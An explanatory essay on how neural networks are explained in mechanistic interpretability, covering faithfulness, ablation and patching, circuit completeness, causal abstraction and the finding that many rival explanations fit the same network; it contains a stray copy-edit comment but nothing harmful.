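# Adequate explanations of neural networks, and the formats that suit non-spatial computation

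## What is being explained, and what non-spatial computation means

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Programmers choose its general form, and an automatic training procedure then changes the numbers little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network may play Go or predict how a protein folds, but nobody has written down how it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is an odd position for a science. Anyone who has the network can read every number in it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value, yet may have no idea why it gives the answers it gives.

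Researchers have explained neural networks in formats such as scores for each part of the input, wiring diagrams, geometric shapes, equations and plain sentences. These explanations need to be judged on several criteria, because a true one may be useless and one that is easy to grasp may be false. The most important criteria are faithfulness (whether the explanation describes what the network does to produce its output), uniqueness (whether it is the only explanation that would pass the same tests), intelligibility (whether a person can reason with it) and brevity. The form of an explanation is also a difficulty, because most people's idea of a good explanation comes from machines and bodily organs, whose parts have locations and push on one another, and much of what a network does has no such layout.

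### Weights, activations and interventions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple non-linear rule. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each entry belongs to one "neuron". Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, one already translated into machine instructions, and the activations to the memory the program uses as it runs.

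A small network can compute the distance between two numbers, x and y. Neuron A computes x − y, neuron B computes y − x, and both turn any negative result into zero. The network's output is the sum of A and B. For the input (5, 3), A outputs 2 and B computes −2 but outputs 0, so the sum is 2. For (3, 5), A outputs 0 and B outputs 2, so the sum is again 2.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, so if r is the list before the layer and f(r) is what the layer computes, the list afterwards is r + f(r). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it.

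Intervening on a network means changing an internal value and observing the effect. Ablation removes a value, usually by setting it to zero. Ablating neuron B in the small network leaves the output for (5, 3) at 2 but reduces the output for (3, 5) from 2 to 0. Patching replaces a value with the corresponding value from another input. Neuron A gives 6 on (9, 3), and substituting that 6 for A's value during a run on (5, 3) changes the output from 2 to 6.

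In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing machine can be described at three levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. The computational level states what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level gives the procedure and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level describes the parts that carry out the procedure. In the small network, the computation is distance. The algorithm subtracts each number from the other, sets any negative result to zero, and adds the two results. The implementation is a handful of weights equal to 1 or −1. A network that squared the difference and took the square root would match this one only at the computational level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that for real networks, researchers know essentially everything about the implementation,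 which is matrix multiplication on known hardware, but lack descriptions at the other two levels.

### Fixing the explanandum

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. To specify it for a neural network, we have to state the network, the behaviour and the set of inputs, and people tend to leave out the inputs. Suppose someone explains the small network by saying that it subtracts the second number from the first. On pairs where the first number is larger, this explanation is correct and complete, because neuron B contributes zero. On all pairs, the same explanation of the same network is wrong about half the time.

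The same thing happens with networks that people use. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An account of how CLIP recognises fruit by shape and colour might work for photographs without writing but fail on the first photograph with a label.

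Anyone explaining a network must also specify what counts as part of it and how precise the explanation should be. A language model, strictly speaking, returns a probability for each possible next token, while a chatbot also includes a rule for picking a token and perhaps search tools or other models. Explaining the probabilities is therefore not enough to explain what the chatbot did. On precision, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. An explanation that predicts a model's most likely answer almost every time may not account for the unlikely ones. That gap matters to someone who needs a safety guarantee, but may not matter to someone who wants a rough way to steer the model.

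### An explanation that is true and useless

Once we fix what is to be explained, every output of a network has at least one exact explanation, the full trace of the computation that produced it. The trace lists each multiplication of a weight by an input, each sum, and every later step up to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x.

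For the small network and the input (5, 3), the trace has six multiplications, and a patient reader would probably spot the distance in them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Processing one token takes very roughly one multiplication per parameter, so reading the trace for a single token at one multiplication a second would take more than 5,500 years. The next token would need a new trace. The trace is true and complete, but it doesn't give its reader understanding, so an explanation must be more than true to be adequate.

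Listing the network's inputs and outputs instead of looking inside it does not help either. With only ten inputs that can each take ten values, the list would have ten billion entries, and every additional input would multiply that by ten. Olah takes this to be the reason for studying the weights, which, like a program's code, are a finite description of behaviour over an enormous space of inputs. But nobody can understand that description without knowing what the activations stand for. His example is the line of code "y = x + 5", which means nothing to a person who does not know what x and y are.

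### Mechanisms, with and without places

One influential account of what an explanation should supply that a trace does not comes from the "new mechanists", philosophers who took biology and neuroscience as their models of science, where earlier philosophers had taken physics. They hold that to explain a phenomenon is to show the mechanism that produces it. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, analyse a mechanism into entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, speak of parts, operations and organisation, and claim only that in many cases in the life sciences, looking for an explanation is looking for the right mechanism. For instance, explaining how blood circulates means describing the chambers, valves and muscle of the heart and what each does to the next.

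The mechanistic account refers to space from the start. Rabiza's (2026) *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) summarises it as holding that entities have a location, a structure and an orientation, and that activities have a place, a rate and a duration. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise treats an emphasis on spatial and temporal constraints as distinctive of mechanistic explanation.

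A steam locomotive fits the account about as well as anything can. Steam enters a cylinder and pushes a piston, which drives a rod that turns the wheel. A mechanic can take the engine apart, move each piece by hand, watch it catch on the next, and make a replacement for a broken one. An engineer's drawing helps because parts that touch in the drawing also touch in the engine. Nobody can study GPT-3 this way, partly because it has so many parts and partly because a printout of its weights has no such contacts to look at.

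Still, mechanisms may not need spatial locations. The three most cited definitions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mention parts, interactions and organisation but not space, so the account could also apply to neural networks. Kästner and Crook apply it to them, as does Rabiza, using three steps from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into sub-tasks, localisation assigns each sub-task to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from the parts to see whether it behaves as before. Kästner and Crook stress that a part can be a pattern spread over many neurons and need not be one of the neurons or layers that programmers specified.

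Both works rely on the same case, a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves. The group spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Researchers sorted the neurons into families by the visual features they respond to, then traced the connections back towards the pixels. They found that edge-like filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the same plan, and its curve detectors responded much as the originals did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a wrong account would very probably have failed. The work is impressive, but an image classifier is the easiest place to try the method because its neurons still correspond to patches of a picture.

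Rabiza considers the objection that networks are not mechanisms. A strict mechanist wants an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, with no placeholders. But a network is an abstract specification that many kinds of chip could run, and an ordinary computer has no physical object corresponding to each neuron. Rabiza replies that a functional description may omit the hardware and still count as a "mechanism sketch". He also cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who finds parts with functions even in an unbuilt Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes letters on a tape.

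This seems right about hardware, since the make of the chip rarely helps explain why a network gives one answer and not another. But the Turing machine is an easier case than a network. Its tape has squares, each square has neighbours, and the reading device moves one square at a time, so the machine has a space, though an imaginary one. A hidden layer (any layer between input and output) generally has no such neighbours. Localising a function there means giving an address, such as "these entries of the activation in layer 3", rather than a position in space. The remaining organisation is which parts feed which others, how strongly, and in what order.

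How well networks divide up in this way is an open question. Kästner and Crook say that decomposability comes in degrees and that researchers find out how decomposable a network is by trying to decompose it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real mechanism. The useful level for a network may likewise depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs or detect deception.

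### Three senses of "non-spatial"

"Non-spatial computation" can mean at least three different things. The division below is this text's own and not a standard one.

The *input* may have no spatial layout. An image's pixels lie on a grid, and the filters of InceptionV1 slide across that grid, so a researcher can overlay the resulting activations on the image and see what matched where. Text has an order but little spatial layout. A pronoun may refer to a noun two words back or two pages back, and the distance between them indicates little about how closely they are related.

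The *parts* may have no meaningful position. For example, a hidden layer might compute h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W holds the incoming weights, b holds constants and σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry separately. The output is Vh, where V holds the outgoing weights. Shuffling the neurons doesn't change the output if each neuron keeps its weights and constant. If P is the matrix that shuffles them and Pᵀ is the one that undoes the shuffle, the new output is VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb), which equals Vσ(Wx + b) because σ treats every entry separately. Four neurons therefore have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equivalent orders, and ten have 3,628,800. A researcher can't learn anything about the computation from the fact that two neurons are next to each other in the file.

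This has limits, since the order of the layers matters, and in an image network so does the patch of the picture that a neuron covers. A neuron can also be meaningful even though its position is not. Olah argues that because the non-linear rule acts on one neuron at a time, it often encourages features (meaningful directions in the space of activations) to line up with single neurons, though he grants that many neurons are hard to interpret this way.

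Finally, the *operation* may be impossible to picture in three dimensions or fewer. An activation with n entries is a point in a space of n dimensions. The distance network has two hidden neurons, so all of their activations can be plotted on a sheet of paper. A layer of 512 neurons needs 512 dimensions, and any flat drawing of that space will place some points close together that are far apart. Even a large layer can sometimes be drawn, though, because the activations that actually occur may all lie along a curve or surface that a person can draw.

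A computation can be non-spatial in one of these senses and not in another. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 take an input with a spatial layout, but the order of the filters within a layer is arbitrary. In the distance network, the two inputs could be prices or ages and the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary, yet a small diagram can show the whole operation.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is a task simple enough to state completely, and researchers have explained it in several formats. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is a + b if that sum is smaller than p, and a + b − p otherwise.

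In the usual experiment, the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol that doesn't show its digits or size. Nothing in the input marks 7 as closer to 8 than to 50, so the task is non-spatial in the first sense. The hidden neurons make it non-spatial in the second sense. Whether it is non-spatial in the third sense depends on the algorithm. Trained networks arrange the numbers around circles, and a single circle is easy to draw, but several at once are harder.

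The task has p² possible inputs, or 12,769 for p = 113. An explanandum can therefore cover every input, which no one can do for a language model. The computational level is also known in advance, including the correct answer for every input, but it doesn't determine the algorithm. A memorised table of 12,769 answers would produce the same outputs as ordinary addition followed by a subtraction, and so would procedures that aren't taught in school.

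## Faithfulness, and how interventions test it

An explanation of a neural network is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network does to produce its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Researchers usually credit this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020; NLP is natural language processing), although the paper took both terms from earlier work. Its example is a model with an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each decision. Programmers train this component on justifications that people wrote, so it learns to write what a person would write, and nothing in the training requires its sentences to describe how the model reached the decision.

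Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They argued that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because nobody has a reason to question it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right, and treats designing explanations to be convincing as an ethical issue. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a further property, utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

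Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't measure its faithfulness. Checking that it predicts the network's outputs is better but not enough. If we explained the small distance network as squaring the difference and taking the root, we would predict every output correctly but get every step wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement about outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and agreement about the steps "explanatory faithfulness". On their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer.

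For the distance network this is easy to check, because each step of its algorithm gives a number that we can compare with a neuron's activation. An explanation of a language model might instead be that a certain layer represents whether the subject is plural. The layer's activation is a list of several hundred numbers, so we can't compare it with "plural" until we decide which activations count as plural. Most of the difficulty in testing faithfulness comes from making this translation and then deciding how to intervene on the network.

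### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic, two of which are that it must be model-level and ontic. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and not a chatbot built around it, so reading the reasoning a chatbot writes out doesn't qualify. An ontic explanation refers to things really present in the network, not to convenient fictions that help us predict it.

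The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from input to output without unexplained gaps. This excludes correlations, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, and statements of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it is wrong. "Neuron B computes y − x and drops negatives" is falsifiable because B would have to output 2 on (3, 5), whereas "Neuron B helps with distance" rules out very little.

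Researchers test causal claims mainly with two kinds of intervention, patching and ablation.

### Ablation and patching

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates patching with an example from grammar. A language model should score "is" above "are" after "The manager", and the opposite after "The managers". Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain neuron encodes whether the noun is singular or plural. She runs the model on "The managers" and saves the neuron's activation, then runs it on "The manager" and records the gap between the scores of "is" and "are". She runs "The manager" again, but this time replaces the neuron's activation with the saved one and lets the later layers compute from there. The change in the gap is the neuron's indirect effect on the output. If the gap shrinks or reverses, the neuron matters to the choice of verb.

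In ablation, the researcher follows the same steps but aims to delete information, and has to choose what to put in its place. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is arbitrary, because later layers may rely on a neuron's usual value being, say, 4. Many researchers therefore use the neuron's average over some set of inputs.

The choice of replacement value can change the result even in the distance network. On the input (5, 3), neuron B is already zero, so setting it to zero makes no difference. But B's average over all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9 is 1.65. Replacing B with this average on (5, 3) changes the output from 2 to 3.65, so B seems to matter even though it contributed nothing on that input.

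Averages can also be values that never occur. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations lie around a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. This is a practical concern for the circles in modular addition networks.

Still, replacing an activation with its average has the advantage of removing only what varies across the averaged inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This replacement removed information about which name appeared twice but kept the information that a name should come next.

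### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads produces most of this behavior. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. To test the claim, they ablated every head outside the circuit and proposed three criteria based on a score F, the average difference between the model's logits for the right name and the wrong name. A logit is the number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. F(M) is the score of the full model, and F(C) is the score of the circuit alone.

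- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K means the circuit with K ablated and M∖K means the full model with K ablated.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, there must be some situation in which removing v makes a difference.

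"Faithfulness" here means behavioural faithfulness, since it compares only outputs. Completeness partly compensates for this by requiring the circuit and the model to fail in the same way.

A toy case shows why a circuit should also be tested for completeness. Suppose a network has two identical components, L and R, each of which outputs 1 when it works and 0 when ablated. The network's output, which is also F, is the larger of the two. A circuit containing only L outputs 1, as the full network does, so it is perfectly faithful. Now suppose K is L, so L is ablated in both the circuit and the network. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still has R and scores 1. The gap is 1, the largest possible, so the circuit is incomplete.

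The circuit containing both L and R is complete, since it is the whole network. It is also minimal, though ablating L alone doesn't show this because the score stays the same. This is why the definition lets us ablate other components first. Once R is ablated, ablating L takes the score from 1 to 0, so the circuit needs L. The same reasoning works for R.

On the real task, the full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to establish because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they built subsets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.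 Every head passed the minimality test, though the effect for some was only about 1% of the model's score.

They also tried a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit they preferred. But ablating random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes similar ideas as necessity and sufficiency. The sufficiency of a set of components is the score with everything else ablated, divided by the full score. Its necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the score with that set ablated to the full score. In the toy network, L has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both numbers with those for random sets of the same size, and checking what the ablation does to unrelated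 behaviours. Both checks seem essential, because damaging a large enough part of a network will spoil almost anything it does.

Without such comparisons, a high necessity score may mean only that the ablation was a large one.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit identifies the parts that matter without saying what they compute. To test a claim about the computation, researchers can ask whether the network responds to interventions as a simpler algorithm would. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this relation precisely. Call the network L and the algorithm H. A translation τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a translation ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

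τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

That is, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it computes a + b, holds the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this claim by replacing the group's activations with those from another input. For example, the base input could be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input 4 + 5 + 6. We run the network on the source and save the group's activations, which should stand for 9. We then run it on the base and overwrite the group's activations with the saved ones. If the claim is right, the network should add the base's 3 to 9 and output 12. If it still outputs 6, replacing the group's activations has no effect on the output for this input. If it outputs 15, the group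 probably carries the whole sum.

An output of 12 does not establish that the group holds a + b, because other sums would give the same output. If the group held b + c, the network would add the source's 11 to the base's 1 and get 12. If it held a + c, the result would be 10 + 2, also 12. Changing the source to 4 + 5 + 9 separates these cases, because a + b still predicts 12 while the other two predict 15. A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including pairs for which the candidate algorithms predict different outputs.

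Testing an explanation also requires swaps that should not change the output. Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues describe alongside interchange interventions, replaces activations with those from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the group holds only a + b, replacing its activations on the base input, 1 + 2 + 3, with those from 0 + 3 + 8 should leave the answer at 6, since 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2. Any other answer means the group also carries other information.

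Geiger and colleagues analyze a network that contains two copies of the distance network's hidden neurons. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and the proposed algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results match. The translation treats the first two inputs as equal if the first pair of neurons have the same value. Inputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce different activations in that pair, but the translation maps both to "not equal". The difference does not affect the rest of the computation, because the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons.

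Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends heavily on which translations between the two we allow. Geiger and colleagues note that looser rules let a network count as representing too many things, and philosophers have long argued that the idea of implementing an algorithm becomes trivial if there are no restrictions.

### Backups, redundant causes and broken chains

Ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as before, but it may not. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified eight of them as backups. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

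This self-repair makes a small effect hard to interpret, and no fixed correction works because the amount of repair varies between inputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The immediate loss is partly due to the shock to downstream regions, so a large effect can also mislead.

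Mueller connects these problems to an old puzzle about causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. L and R in the toy network have the same structure. One remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Another is to start with both components off and restore one. Restoring L brings the output back to 1, an effect that ablating L alone would miss.

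It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes of this kind in a large language model. Several components often push an output in the same direction, but their effects usually add up, so each one still has a measurable effect. The backup heads differ because they take over only when the main heads are removed.

One event can also cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made her duck, and ducking saved her life, but the boulder did not save her life. Similarly, in the distance network, changing the input from (5, 3) to (3, 5) takes neuron A from 2 to 0, and the output on (5, 3) depends on A. Yet the output is 2 for both inputs, because neuron B produces it on (3, 5).

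A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can miss how the network builds its intermediate steps. Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. When he searched for causes of that feature instead of the output, he found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. Keeping every local cause would make the explanation too long to read, so he recommends keeping some of them and testing on more varied inputs.

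### Scores that change with the method

The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit came from one way of ablating. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and ablated at every token instead of only at those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Ablating connections at the specified tokens fits the original claim best, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

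The average also hid large differences between sentences. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Extreme percentages arise when the full model barely prefers one name, because the calculation then divides by almost zero. They also make the result depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the model scores 4 and 0.1 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3.6 and 0.3, dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 95%, but averaging the two percentages (90% and 300%) gives 195%.

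Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a program had been compiled into its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information and breaks the network, while patching it from another input changes nothing. The connection belongs to the circuit if working out positions is part of the task, and the choice of ablation decides whether it is. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used patching, but judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully succeeded. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when judged against the patching circuit.

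I-free readings of this result range from harsh to mild, and the milder one fits the evidence better.

The different scores are mostly answers to different questions, so a faithfulness score means little unless its ablation method comes with it.

Later work has not removed the problem. Barez and colleagues point to a 2026 metric that keeps recovery scores between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to compare, but researchers using it still have to choose what replaces the original activations. Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of sentences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences with two people. The circuit scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

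### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and they distinguish the kinds of claim a study might make. For every kind, the result depends on how it was measured. Researchers should also treat the unit they study, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis, since the computation may be organised at another level.

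The weakest claim is that a network represents some information, usually because a classifier can be trained to predict that information from the activations. The network may not use it. For example, a modular addition network has to distinguish 113 possible input numbers, so a flexible enough classifier could predict from its early activations whether an input number is prime, even though the network doesn't need this to compute the sum. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and see the expected change downstream.

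Even then, we know only that the component is causally relevant. To find its causal role, meaning the operation it performs, we need experiments for which the proposed operations predict different results, including what should stay the same. The choice of 4 + 5 + 9 as a source above is a small example.

Knowing each component's role does not show how the components are organised, that is, how their roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could maintain the plan and restore the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have shown. Hu and colleagues then recommend checking what stays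 the same across inputs, training runs and models, and using the results to reconsider the original choice of unit.

A single intervention result comes early in this sequence. For example, ablating neuron B on (3, 5) shows that the distance network's output on that input depends on B having its usual value instead of zero. It doesn't show how B gets that value, which might be by subtracting or by looking up the answer in a memorised table of pairs. Patching in B's value from (2, 9) gives an output of 7 in either case, so further interventions on B alone will not distinguish the two. A researcher would have to examine the weights leading into B, or try a pair of numbers that the table could not contain.

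<!-- Copy-edit: in "Faithfulness, completeness and minimality", for "seem essential to me-free reporting of results:" read "seem essential, because"; in "Scores that change with the method", for "I-free readings" read "Readings". -->

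## Rival explanations that pass the same test

Interventions can eliminate many explanations of a network and still leave more than one. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They fixed a behaviour and a set of tests, then counted the explanations that passed. Two explanations were rivals only if they had the same purpose and level of detail but named different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so a rough and a detailed description of one procedure would not be rivals.

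### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The researchers wanted to check every candidate explanation, so the networks had to be very small. Their main example network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. An explanation had to specify which simpler logical operations, such as AND and OR, the network combines, and which neurons carry them out.

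The distance network also computes XOR if its inputs are only 0 or 1. Neuron A is 1 on the input (1, 0), neuron B is 1 on (0, 1), and the output is their sum. We could describe this last step as "A or B" or as "exactly one of A and B". The two descriptions agree on every input because no input turns both neurons on. Patching B's value from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) turns both on and makes the output 2, but which description this supports depends on how we interpret a 2. The last step is "A or B" if any output above zero counts as "yes", and "exactly one of A and B" if only a 1 does.

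Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2, or propose an algorithm and then look for activations that behave like its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on the XOR network.

The circuit search ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. Assigning logical operations to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations gave an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. The search that started from the algorithm covered only two ways of computing XOR. Both passed every interchange intervention, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

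The same thing happened when they trained many more networks on various logical operations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These figures leave out networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. The totals depend on what counts as a separate explanation, but they were almost never close to one.

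Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer spare parts. The reduction stopped being significant after four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. This is limited evidence about large networks, because the hidden layers they searched had only three neurons each.

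### Mapping any network to any algorithm

These experiments used simple translations between activations and logical values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction and allows translations of any complexity. It proves that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm that does the same task as a network, some translation makes the two match perfectly.

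Their translation converts a layer's activation into an equally long list of new variables and assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. To intervene, a researcher replaces the assigned values with those from another input, converts the list back into an activation, and lets the later layers run as usual. The conversion has to be reversible but can otherwise take any form. The theorem assumes that:

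- the possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for every step of the algorithm in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

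The distance network breaks the second assumption, because (5, 3) and (9, 7) both give A = 2 and B = 0. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies it, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

Modular addition shows why the proof works. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 by some unknown method and meets the proof's assumptions. We want to match it to the school method, which computes s = a + b and then subtracts 113 if s is at least 113. We give each of the 12,769 input pairs a serial number, and our translation turns a layer's activation into several copies of that number. One copy stands for s, which we can compute because the serial number identifies the pair, and the other copies are spare. In an ordinary run all the copies agree,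 and the translation turns them back into the original activation.

Now we run the network on (1, 2) but replace the copy that stands for s with the one from (60, 70). Under the school method, s is now 130 and the output should be 17. The spare copies still identify (1, 2), so the copies no longer match, which never happens in an ordinary run. Nothing determines which activation this mixture should become, so we choose one that makes the later layers output 17. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. In fact there are infinitely many, so we can give every mixture its own activation and keep the translation reversible.

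The school method of addition now passes every interchange intervention, even if the network doesn't use it, because our translation does the addition with an enormous lookup table.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that such translations exist but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The simplest used individual neurons, the linear kind rotated the activations first, and the non-linear kind was a reversible neural network. The researchers measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

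One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear translations, accuracy fell substantially by the third layer of a trained network, which suggested that the comparisons happened earlier. With non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happened. Even in an untrained network, non-linear translations reached over 80% accuracy on this yes-or-no task.

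One algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, did not fit. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear translation was too small for it. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding such translations as a general result, although it occurred with only this algorithm in the main experiments.

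They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded which of the two people did the giving. With a non-linear translation, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size, with accuracies of up to 100%. These models could not do the task, so the fit is not evidence of how a model does it. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network gets the task right.

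The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex translation was nearly perfect before and throughout training. The accuracy of the linear translation rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

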